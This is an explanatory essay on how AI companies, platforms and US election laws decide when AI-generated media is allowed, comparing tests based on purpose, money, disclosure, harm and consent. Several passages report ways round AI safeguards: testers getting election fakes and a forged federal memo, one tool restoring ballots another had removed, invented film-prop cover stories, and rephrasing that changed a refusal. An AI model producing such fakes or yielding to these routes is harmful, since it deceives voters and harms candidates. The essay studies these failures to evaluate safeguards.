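# Purpose, money, disclosure or harm: how rules on AI-generated media decide what is allowed

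## The tests a rule can use, and who applies them

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that software, usually AI, has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. AI companies, social platforms and legislatures all write rules on when people may make or share synthetic media. The rules differ mainly in which fact decides a case: why someone made the material, whether money was involved, whether viewers know it is synthetic, its likely effects, or whether the person shown consented.

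A rule that tests the maker's purpose and a rule that tests the probable effect can treat similar clips differently. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, announcing that the election was off and that she was withdrawing, and urging her supporters not to vote. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the head of Britain's Electoral Commission thinks a clip like that would move "a significant amount of votes" in a British election. If a comedian had made almost the same clip as a sketch about a candidate who cannot face one more debate, and posted it for followers who understood the joke, a purpose test would allow the sketch but not the original deepfake. An effect test might prohibit both, because a voter who comes across the sketch after a stranger has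 reposted it without the comedian's name sees a candidate quitting the race.

Campaigns already argue over whether AI-generated ads are parody. In 2026, Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, ran AI-generated ads that showed his opponent Vikki Goodwin at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint, and Patrick's spokesperson called the video "obvious parody" (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*).

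### Five tests

The technique used to make synthetic media does little to show whether a rule should allow it. The Partnership on AI, whose members come from industry, the media, universities and civil society, published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* in 2023. Its list of techniques that can be used responsibly or to cause harm includes depicting a real person doing something they never did. The responsible uses include satire, art and education, and the harms include fraud and voter suppression. Rule-makers therefore need some further fact to tell these cases apart.

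A purpose test depends on what the creator or sharer was trying to achieve, and a commercial-motive test depends on whether somebody makes or seeks money from the content. Both concern the person behind the clip, so two people with identical files can get different results. A likely-harm test depends on what the content would probably do to viewers, to the person it shows or to an election, so identical files shown to the same audience get the same result whatever their makers intended.

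A disclosure test allows content if the people who make or post it tell viewers that it is synthetic. A consent test depends on whether the person depicted agreed. Both facts are useful as proxies for purpose and harm. Someone who labels a clip as AI is probably not trying to pass it off as footage, and viewers who read the label are less likely to mistake it for footage. Someone who has the subject's permission probably means no harm, and the subject has less reason to complain. An enforcer can also check for a label or permission without having to establish intent or predict the content's effect on an election.

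Labels and consent fail in predictable ways as stand-ins for harm. In Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out that people who watch a public figure do something bad may keep the negative feeling even when they know the scene is fake. A label does not remove that feeling. A consent test would prohibit most satire, because satirists seldom have their target's permission, but it would allow a synthetic clip that misleads every voter who sees it if the candidate shown had agreed to appear.

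### Who applies them, and what they can see

A test is only as good as the evidence in front of the person applying it, and that depends on when they come in.

The AI company is the first to apply a rule, before any media exists. Its staff and filters can see the account and the user's exact words, but not the caption, the audience or the use. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, spent much of 2026 asking AI tools for fake election images, video and audio. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that every tool the team tested produced convincing fakes, including a federal memo announcing millions of ineligible voters. Ahmed rightly reads this as a failure of safeguards. The tests also show that a company can learn little about intent from a request, because the researchers did not want to deceive anybody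 and a propagandist could have typed the same words. To permit one and refuse the other, a company would have to rely on the account's history or the user's own explanation.

No single company sees the whole process of making a fake, either. The team asked the video company Runway's tool for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They then uploaded that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, and it did.

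Account history can make up for some of this. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the bylines of seven imaginary reporters, in outlets around the world. A single request for a journalist's biography is unremarkable, but a history of seven invented journalists and almost 100 articles is hard to explain innocently. The material was text, but the same reasoning applies to images.

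A platform applies its rules after someone has posted the content. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the evidence available to a platform in unusual detail in its ruling *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). In May 2023 a Facebook user posted seven seconds of real footage of Biden, looped so that he seemed to be touching his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately, with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Meta could see the caption, the loop and the reach, which was fewer than 30 views and no shares. Meta told the Board that it decides whether a video would mislead people by looking for visible traces of editing, a disclaimer in the caption, and absurdity, such as a person surfing on the moon. Meta can check all of these in the post itself, but it could not see the user's reasons there, and the user declined the Board's invitation to explain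 them.

Even judging a post by its visible content requires some interpretation. Fact-checkers had already rated other copies of the Biden video, some of which went viral, but they rated each video together with its caption, so their ratings did not apply to this post. Meta is wary of automatically labelling every copy of a video because a copy may have a caption explaining that the video is fake.

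A court acts last but has access to the most evidence. The parties can demand messages between campaign staff, invoices and early drafts, and can question the maker under oath. They can also argue that the conduct was repeated. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Wisconsin congressional candidate, complained of a "pattern" of misleading AI videos in a cease-and-desist letter to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden. But a trial is much slower than the system Britain's Electoral Commission is building, which is meant to warn candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake being posted.

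### What the law means by intent

"Intent" can mean several states of mind, and a purpose test in a statute has to pick one. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have borrowed from, ranks four, and has a separate category of offences that require none of them. The examples below use a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from an election.

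| Mental state | Meaning under the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A rival's aide posts the clip so that the candidate's supporters will stay at home |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | A page owner who doesn't care who wins posts it for the clicks, sure that many followers will believe it |
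| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A user who suspects that the clip is fake shares it anyway on the eve of the vote |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk and was not | A local news editor runs it as fact without calling the campaign |
| None required | Doing the act is enough | A broadcaster airs it without a compulsory AI label, honestly believing it genuine |

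Recklessness and negligence both require a gross lapse, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. The mental states rank from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence, and proving one also proves those below it. If a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. It allows liability without any mental state only for minor offences and under statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended it.

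A single offence can also require different states of mind about different facts, such as whether a clip is fake and whether viewers will believe it. A comedian who shares a deepfake sketch knows it is fake but does not want anyone to believe it. The comedian would break a law against knowingly sharing a fake, but not one that requires the purpose of deceiving voters.

Lower levels of fault, such as recklessness, depend less on the person's aims and more on the clip. Deciding whether a poster ignored a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" requires asking what the clip was likely to do, which is also the question in a likely-harm test. So the comedian could be cleared under a rule that requires purpose but liable under one that requires only recklessness, for instance for posting the sketch unlabelled to strangers on the night before the vote. The joke would still matter, because a court applying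 the Code considers the nature and purpose of the conduct when it weighs the risk.

### Two errors, and how people exploit a test

An enforcer can block media that should be allowed or allow media that should be blocked, and avoiding one error tends to lead to the other. For example, accepting every claim of parody will let through some people who are lying, but removing everything that might fool somebody will also remove genuine parody.

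The errors a rule produces depend partly on how precisely it is written. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes bright-line rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. People can also follow a rule more reliably because they can easily find out what it requires.

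Meta's policy at the time of the Biden clip combined a bright line with a standard. It covered only AI-made video of people saying words they had not said, so an ordinary edit of something Biden appeared to do was excluded, however nasty. The standard was whether the video would mislead an average person, and the Board's members disagreed on this. Most thought the loop was too obvious to fool anyone about the editing, but a minority thought the video could still mislead. Standards are also hard to apply at scale. The Board had learned in earlier cases that only specialist teams, not the reviewers who handle most posts, apply Meta rules that need extra context.

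Bright-line rules can also be unclear. The Texas law that Goodwin invoked bars AI ads meant to influence an election within 30 days of it, and Goodwin argues that the 30 days should count back from the start of early voting.

Another drawback of precision is that people who know exactly what an enforcer will check can arrange to satisfy the check. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) note that decision-makers can rarely measure the thing they care about, so they use proxies for it. They define gaming as deliberately changing the proxy without changing the thing itself. If an insurer judges health by food purchases and fitness trackers, a customer can buy carrots and not eat them, or put the tracker on a dog. With AI-generated media, a user can tell a chatbot that a forged memo is a film prop, or write "parody" under a clip meant to fool people. Redrawing the clip as a cartoon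 would not be gaming, because fewer viewers would then mistake it for real footage, which was the purpose of the rule.

Some proxies are much easier to game than others. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that officials and companies exaggerate the danger of gaming, which depends on how closely the proxy is tied to the real criterion, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions. A stated purpose does badly on all three counts because it is only loosely connected to the real purpose, is easy to change, and leads to the wrong decision if false. Messages that a campaign's staff sent one another months before a lawsuit are far harder to fake. Labels fall in between. A label that viewers notice does some good even if the poster added it grudgingly, while one in tiny grey type can meet the requirement without informing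 viewers.

Few rule-makers rely on a single test. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published policies of 40 popular social platforms in 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI content. The policies' measures included applying existing content rules to AI material, requiring labels and limiting what creators could earn from it.

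A single provision often combines several tests. The Partnership on AI asks creators to be open about how they obtained the subject's consent, except where the work has reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive ends, so its consent test has an exception based on purpose. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy AI systems to disclose deepfakes. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so whether the duty applies depends on what the person was using the system for. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from impersonating a person without explicit disclosure "in order to deceive", but allows for exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm.

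## How AI companies judge what a request is for

### Google and the aim to deceive

Four of the five clauses in Google's section on misinformation and misleading activities ban something only when it is done "in order to deceive". They cover impersonation, misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health and law, misleading claims about government or democratic processes, and passing generated material off as wholly human work. The fifth clause covers frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions", where the phrase would add little. Google last changed this text on 17 December 2024 and still had it on its site in August 2026.

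The phrase "in order to" requires what the Model Penal Code calls purpose. The wording may therefore not cover a page owner who posts the fake withdrawal video for clicks, because the deception is only a side effect of making money. The impersonation clause is even harder to break, because it requires both an aim to deceive and a lack of "explicit disclosure". A user who puts a visible disclaimer on a cloned voice does not break it, whatever the motive. Without the disclaimer, the user breaks it only if Google concludes that the aim was to deceive.

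Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or for public benefit. It added these exceptions when it rewrote the policy, a change that *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes as a simplification that introduced no new policies and left enforcement the same. The exceptions are also mostly about purpose, which makes them redundant for misleading media, since an artist who doesn't intend to deceive anyone hasn't broken any of the four clauses. They matter more for bans that don't mention deception, such as the one on violent content, but a film-maker can't count on an exception there because Google says only that it "may" make one.

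### Anthropic moves from purpose to appearance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewritten its rules on political content twice since Google last changed its policy. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) counts five versions of Anthropic's whole policy since September 2023. The *Usage Policy* (2024), effective from 6 June that year, banned campaign content outright. A narrower version followed on 15 September 2025. The current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections, so the 2025 version applied during the campaign.

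| Subject | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a candidate or cause | Full ban | No general ban | No general ban |
| Targeting individual voters | Falls under the ban on advocacy | Ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting" | No separate ban |
| Political fakes | Ban on false information about candidates and voting | Ban on content "designed to deceive or mislead voters", including synthetic media of political figures | Ban on content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet, including media "not disclosed as synthetic" |
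| Impersonation in general | Ban on misleading people about origin "without consent or legal right" | Same wording | Ban on misleading people about origin, except in "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" |
| Discouraging people from voting | Ban on false information that does so | Ban on content "designed to suppress voter turnout" by deception or intimidation | Nearly the same wording |

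Anthropic's 2024 rule banned trying to persuade people, even honestly. It included advocacy for any "issue or position", so read literally it covered a student's essay in favour of a carbon tax. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company explained that it had thought a blanket ban appropriate while the risks to democratic processes were unknown, but that users had found it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

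The 2025 replacement was a more familiar kind of purpose test, although "designed to deceive" can describe either what the maker wanted or what the object is like. A reviewer can call a forged official memo designed to deceive without knowing anything about the person who asked for it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, describes most of the company's changes as clarifications of existing rules. That is believable for political fakes, since reviewers could already have been judging the content by its appearance.

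The new wording settles the ambiguity. The election section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars content that would "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of a real candidate", and it extends the ban to officials, election authorities, campaigns and news outlets. A reviewer has to work out who the content seems to come from, who really made it and whether anyone told the audience, but not why they made it. Under the 2025 clause, the comedian whose sketch shows a candidate quitting the race could have argued that it was a joke. Under the new clause, that argument fails if the clip looks like the candidate's own announcement and carries no label. A clear label takes the clip outside the clause, even if a rival made it hoping that careless viewers would miss the label. The rival's clip might still break the clause on turnout, which kept the word "designed" and so still depends on purpose.

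The exemption for parody, satire and fiction is in a different part of the policy, under the impersonation rule in the section on disinformation. Until November, that rule made an exception for people who had "consent or legal right", but the exception now depends on disclosure instead. A candidate's consent could once have excused a synthetic interview that voters took for a real one. It probably no longer does unless viewers learn that the interview is synthetic. The change hurts deadpan satire, which does not work when a notice announces that it is a joke.

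The election section still has two gaps. First, it has no parody exemption of its own, and it separately bans "false or misleading information" about candidates without mentioning purpose or labels. A labelled sketch of a candidate withdrawing is false, but Anthropic does not say whether it counts as information. Second, the new clause is a poor fit for scenes that do not purport to be messages. A fake hidden-camera clip of a candidate taking a bribe, for example, does not appear to come "from or on behalf of" the candidate. The 2025 wording easily covered such a clip, but a reviewer today would probably have to rely on the ban on false information.

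There is also a problem of timing. A company that has only the request in front of it cannot see a future label any more than it can see a motive. The label does become visible later, though, when anyone can look at the post and check for it. (Companies can also build a mark into the file itself, which is a matter for the rules on disclosure.)

Anthropic's rules on organised deception still refer to purpose. A new section on deceptive campaigns bars users from running fake accounts, personas or media outlets "in order to mislead people" about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. The company wrote that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The rules against this were previously scattered over several sections, and the new one covers both political and commercial deception. The purpose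 of a campaign is easier to infer than that of a single picture, as it was with the Iranian operation's seven invented reporters.

### OpenAI's line at scale and distribution

Anthropic now lets campaigns use Claude to write honest, personalised appeals to voters, but OpenAI does not allow this with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* ban making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether openly or by implication, even if the messaging is true. A campaign may not have ChatGPT write its emails, texts or social media posts, or produce different versions of a message for different groups of voters, even if staff check every one before it goes out. Campaigns also may not use the tools to decide which voter should get which message. The rule binds all users, including those with no link to a campaign. OpenAI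 confirmed in October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that the rule applies to images and video.

OpenAI allows help with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver, and with slogans that someone will speak. It also allows internal memos, research summaries and data analysis for budgets or planning. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". This implies that its concern is how easily AI can produce persuasion in bulk, which a candidate who has to deliver each speech cannot do.

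Scale and distribution therefore play the role that purpose plays in Google's rule. One clear advantage is that they show up partly in the company's own records. If an account produces four hundred versions of an appeal, or connects a model to a mailing tool, the records show it whatever explanation the user gives. To hide the scale, the user would have to split the work among several accounts, which takes effort.

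OpenAI still has to rely on the user's stated purpose to apply its ban when the message is short and the audience is large. A campaign can send one email to a million people, but a request for one email looks ordinary. Six paragraphs on school funding could be a speech or a mailing, and OpenAI can tell which only if the user says. The ban also affects honest users unevenly, because a town council candidate who cannot afford a copywriter loses more from it than a senator with a communications staff.

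In January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Mozilla (2024) reported that on 15 January, the day OpenAI published its approach to that year's elections, the researcher Jesse McCrosky used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to produce personalised campaign ads for several imaginary voters. This took about five minutes and no special prompting. The requests did not hide their purpose, so a failure to recognise intent cannot explain the result. OpenAI had apparently written the rule without training the model to follow it.

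### What a company can learn about a user

Most requests reveal less than McCrosky's did, and a model's response can depend heavily on phrasing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe giving two requests to o3, a model the company had trained to refuse harmful ones. Both asked for the same technical details for setting off a firework composition from a distance, and the answer would have been equally useful to an arsonist in either case. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was a little blunter.

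Asking users for their reasons doesn't help much either, because they can easily make them up. If a company let its image tool draw ballot tampering for anyone who mentioned a film, other people who wanted such images would mention one too, and the company couldn't tell them from real film-makers. Real film-makers have no way to prove their claim in a chat window. False accounts of what a request is for do get past filters, and companies have to rely on something other than the request to defend against them.

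A company can judge a request's purpose partly from the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two tests from April of how well its models judge purpose. The first used 600 single prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate. Some of the legitimate prompts asked for campaign content, which the 2024 policy would have treated as a violation. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The second test simulated conversations in which somebody builds an influence operation step by step, and the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The drop is consistent with a bad purpose being easier to hide across several ordinary-looking steps. Anthropic wrote and graded both tests, which measured the models without the monitoring used in the released product. Neither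 test is much evidence about images or video.

Account history and volume are harder to fake than a stated purpose, since a false story has to stay consistent over weeks of use. Google combines automated systems with human reviewers, who look for "activity and behavior" that suggest misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of a violation, and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI has similar investigators and has published reports on their findings since February 2024.

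Companies also choose how sure they must be of a violation before they act. Google writes that it notifies users once it has confirmed a violation, may restrict their accounts if they repeat it, and lets them appeal. Anthropic's threshold is lower and has recently fallen. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy let the company act if it were to "learn" of a violation, while the new one lets it act if it were to "suspect" one. Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use, to its existing options of throttling, suspension and termination. Adding milder responses while lowering the threshold makes sense if logs can rarely prove a user's purpose, because a wrongly suspected user loses less from a warning than from a ban. That user still has to show their innocence, though.

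When violations are rare, a filter can easily flag more innocent requests than real violations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained a request that broke the election rules. That is roughly 5,100 election conversations and 20 violations per million. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate election conversations would flag about 50 innocent ones and catch at most 20 real violations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, so the same filter would have raised some 500 false alarms per million.

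The 0.002% figure includes only violations that could be recognised from the conversation, so a propagandist with a plausible cover story would be counted as a legitimate user. It is good evidence that open abuse is rare on Claude, but weaker evidence about concealed abuse.

Some companies avoid the problem in other fields by checking who the user is. Anthropic lets security and life-science users apply for looser safeguards through verification programmes, and OpenAI gives vetted security professionals access to models for cyber defence. Users therefore can't get this access just by claiming to be security researchers. Neither company's election rules offer similar verification to satirists or documentary makers, and it is unclear who would decide which satirists qualified.

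### Judging the answer instead of the user

Yuan and colleagues propose relying less on the user's intent. OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. The new method, safe-completion training, focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. OpenAI used it in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from worked examples, each with a chain of reasoning that consults OpenAI's written policy for the category of request and ends in one of three kinds of answer. It can answer in full, give general guidance that leaves out the operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. In the second stage, the model practises and a pair of automated graders score each response between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The model's reward is the product:

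*r* = *h* × *s*

Because the two scores are multiplied rather than added, a very helpful answer can't make up for being dangerous. A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, and a flat refusal earns next to nothing because *h* is close to zero. To use made-up numbers, a detailed answer that partly breaks the policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.45. A general answer that stays within the policy might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model does better by leaving the dangerous part out. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for safe alternatives and for explaining a refusal, so the model can still earn some reward when it cannot do what the user asked.

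OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Under the old version, the model was supposed to refuse requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means that the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. When GPT-5 was given the firework request that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draw up a checklist for a supplier.

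Under the policy, a user's stated intent now counts mainly against them. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give anybody else. A stated good purpose, however, does not make a dangerous answer less dangerous. This addresses the problem of invented purposes, since users gain nothing by inventing a bad one, but it disadvantages people whose good purpose is real. A licensed pyrotechnician who needs the firework figures, for example, gets the same checklist as everyone else.

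The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They compared two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training, which makes it the fairer test. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5, also differed in many other ways.

| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, matched pair | 87% | 90% |
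| More helpful answer, matched pair | 30% | 53% |
| Safe answers, o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful answer, o3 and GPT-5 | 32% | 56% |

These figures come from a separate exercise in which three to five people judged each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The remaining helpfulness votes were ties. The gain in helpfulness is large in both pairs, but the gain in safety is small in the matched one. The automated graders rated the matched safe-completion model safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on openly malicious ones overall, and slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. But on 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

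One of the automated results should be discounted somewhat. The matched model's helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but that scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition. A model that declines and adds a useful suggestion will score higher even though the malicious user gets no closer to the goal. The suggestion still helps someone whom the classifier has wrongly labelled malicious, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier tends to err in that direction.

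Later work still includes refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests a model should answer and requests it should refuse, but aims to improve responses to the latter by steering models towards constructive alternatives.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to synthetic media. The experiments covered text on illicit activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information, but no images or election material. The method works best when a vaguer answer is safer, as with instructions for explosives. A fake letter from an election office does harm if people believe the office wrote it, and a shorter or vaguer letter may be just as believable.

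### Election fraud as a cartoon

For pictures, OpenAI can adjust the degree of realism. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, it announced that its image tool now answers requests for scenes of election interference, or for images that may discourage voting, with a cartoon-style illustration instead of a photorealistic picture. This is meant to reduce the risk that people will take an imagined scene for "documentary evidence" while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. OpenAI's bans on election interference and on discouraging voters still apply to the cartoons.

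The subject of the picture triggers the change to a drawing, whatever explanation the user gives. A propagandist and a cartoonist who both ask for a man stuffing a ballot box get the same drawing. It is much less useful to the propagandist, who wanted something that could pass for a photograph, while the cartoonist may have lost nothing. A refusal would have stopped both, so the approach appeals to a company that cannot tell them apart because it does less harm to honest users who are treated as suspects. Some honest users still lose out, such as a documentary maker who wants a realistic reconstruction of a real fraud and gets a drawing instead.

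A cartoon can still spread a lie, such as a drawing of officials shredding ballots with a caption that names a real county. The drawing doesn't look like proof, and although some people will believe the caption, they would have believed it without a picture. The more serious limit is that OpenAI's cartoon-style rule covers only certain scenes. A realistic picture of a candidate collapsing at a rally shows no election interference, so the rule would apply only if OpenAI's system judged that the picture might discourage voting.

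Forged documents, such as the federal memo that the Brennan Center's testers obtained, are harder still. The harm comes from the letterhead and official phrasing. Drawing the memo in a cartoon style would make it useless as a forgery, but OpenAI's announcement is about imagined scenes, and it isn't clear that a page of typed text counts as one.

A second company's tool can also undo this kind of safeguard, as Gemini did when it put the ballots back into Runway's picture. If another company's tool will turn one of OpenAI's cartoons into a photograph, a user needs only one more step and doesn't have to explain anything. The second company would then be judging only a request to restyle a drawing.

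## Proving intent under election law

A prosecutor can learn far more about a person's purpose than an AI company can, but must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Texas passed the first state law against election deepfakes in 2019. Minnesota passed a broader one in 2023 and amended it the next year. Both make intent part of the crime. The table lists the elements of each crime, which are the separate facts a prosecutor must prove, as written in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* and in *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* in the Minnesota Statutes.

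| Element | Texas | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Creating the video and causing its publication | Disseminating the item, or agreeing to do so |
| Material | Video that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Video, audio or images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them |
| State of mind about the fake | Intent to deceive when making it | Knowledge that it is a deepfake, or reckless disregard of whether it is |
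| Aim | To injure a candidate or influence the result | The same |
| Consent | Irrelevant | No offence if the person shown agreed |
| Timing | Within 30 days of an election | Within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts |
| Usual maximum penalty | A year in jail and a $4,000 fine | 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine |

The Texas offence is narrow. The same person must create the video and cause its publication, so a campaign that runs a supporter's clip has arguably committed no crime, and neither has anyone who merely shares it. The law does not cover a cloned voice on the telephone, because it is not video. *H.B. No. 2795*, which state representative James Talarico proposed in 2025, would extend the offence to people who have someone else make the deepfake before they publish it, and would drop the 30-day window.

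Texas's most demanding requirement is in its definition of a "deep fake video", which must be created "with the intent to deceive". A comedian's sketch of a candidate quitting the race is therefore not a deepfake in Texas, even if thousands of voters believe it. Minnesota's definition depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe, not on the maker's aims.

Under Minnesota's law, a second conviction within five years can bring five years in prison. A candidate for state or local office who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or the office, so a jury's finding about intent could undo an election. The attorney general, local prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate likely to suffer injury can also ask a court to stop a violation, which matters because few criminal trials could finish before the vote.

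### Intent to influence an election

An honest television ad about an opponent's tax votes and a forged confession are both meant to influence an election and injure a candidate. The intent element therefore separates campaign material from everything else, but does almost nothing to separate deceptive campaign material from honest campaign material. It is also very easy to prove, because the ad itself is usually enough evidence.

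Vikki Goodwin's Texas complaint over Dan Patrick's AI-generated ads shows how easily the requirement of intent to influence an election can be met. The lieutenant governor's campaign clearly wanted to influence the result. Apart from the dispute over when the 30 days begin, the case would depend on whether the makers intended to deceive, which is the question the "obvious parody" defence addresses. A prosecutor would need evidence such as a message in which staff hoped viewers would think the "taxes" shirt was real.

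Another clause of the same section of Texas law makes it a crime to misstate the true source of a campaign communication, with the same intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. According to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024), a Texas appeals court still held that clause unconstitutional in 2023 in *Ex parte Stafford*, and the state's highest criminal court agreed that August to review the ruling.

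The intent requirement sensibly excludes newsrooms that broadcast a fake to expose it and researchers who generate fakes to test a company's safeguards, because neither wants to change the election result. Excluding people who spread fakes for money is harder to justify, and the two states may treat them differently. The Texas Penal Code defines intent as a person's "conscious objective or desire". Minnesota's criminal code also counts someone who believes that the act, if successful, will cause the result. The page owner who posts the withdrawal video for clicks, sure that the candidate will lose votes, would probably have the required intent in Minnesota but not in Texas.

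Platforms are the least likely to be liable under a law that requires intent. X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in 2025, arguing that the state's deepfake law violated the Constitution and conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it risked breaking the law. According to the decision, which the law professor Goldman quotes at length in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, X had not shown that it knowingly spread deepfakes, and it was "agnostic about a user's motivation" for posting them. Even if X knew that a particular post was a deepfake, the decision said, its terms of service made clear that it did not endorse the user's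 intent. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer conceded the point about intent in court.

This reading gives platforms a reason to stay indifferent. A company that shows a deepfake to millions of people but has no view on who should win does not commit the offence, although the user who posted it might.

### The Biden robocalls

The best-known attempt to prove intent over an election deepfake did not rely on a deepfake statute. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number associated with a prominent New Hampshire Democrat. Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted he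 was behind the call.

In May 2024, the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced felony charges of voter suppression and misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate against Steven Kramer (*Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). The Free Speech Project at Georgetown University counted 26 charges at the outset, of which 22 went to trial, 11 of each kind. Fortune (2024) reported that voter suppression carries three and a half to seven years in prison, and impersonation up to a year in jail.

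Kramer said that he had meant to warn people about the dangers of AI. That motive is compatible with intent, which concerns whether a person wanted a result, not why they wanted it. Someone who burns down a house to show how slow the fire brigade is has still committed arson. Similarly, a consultant who wanted to alarm the country might have wanted voters to fall for the call, because it would not have alarmed anyone if nobody had believed it.

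New Hampshire's voter-suppression law makes it a crime to knowingly attempt to deter a person from voting with deceptive or misleading information. "Knowingly" is a lower standard than purpose, and anyone who tells thousands of Democrats to stay at home must expect some of them to do it. But "attempt" suggests purpose, since people do not usually attempt things they are not trying to do. A juror who believed Kramer could have concluded that he meant the call as a demonstration and was not trying to keep voters at home.

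There was good reason to doubt Kramer's story that the call was a demonstration. A demonstration needs somebody to reveal it, and Kramer spoke up only after the press had identified him. He had also done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though he said he had acted alone. In his favour, regulators tightened the rules on AI-generated calls soon afterwards, as someone trying to raise an alarm might have hoped. Kramer also denied that the call had reduced turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but an attempt to deter voters is a crime whether or not it works.

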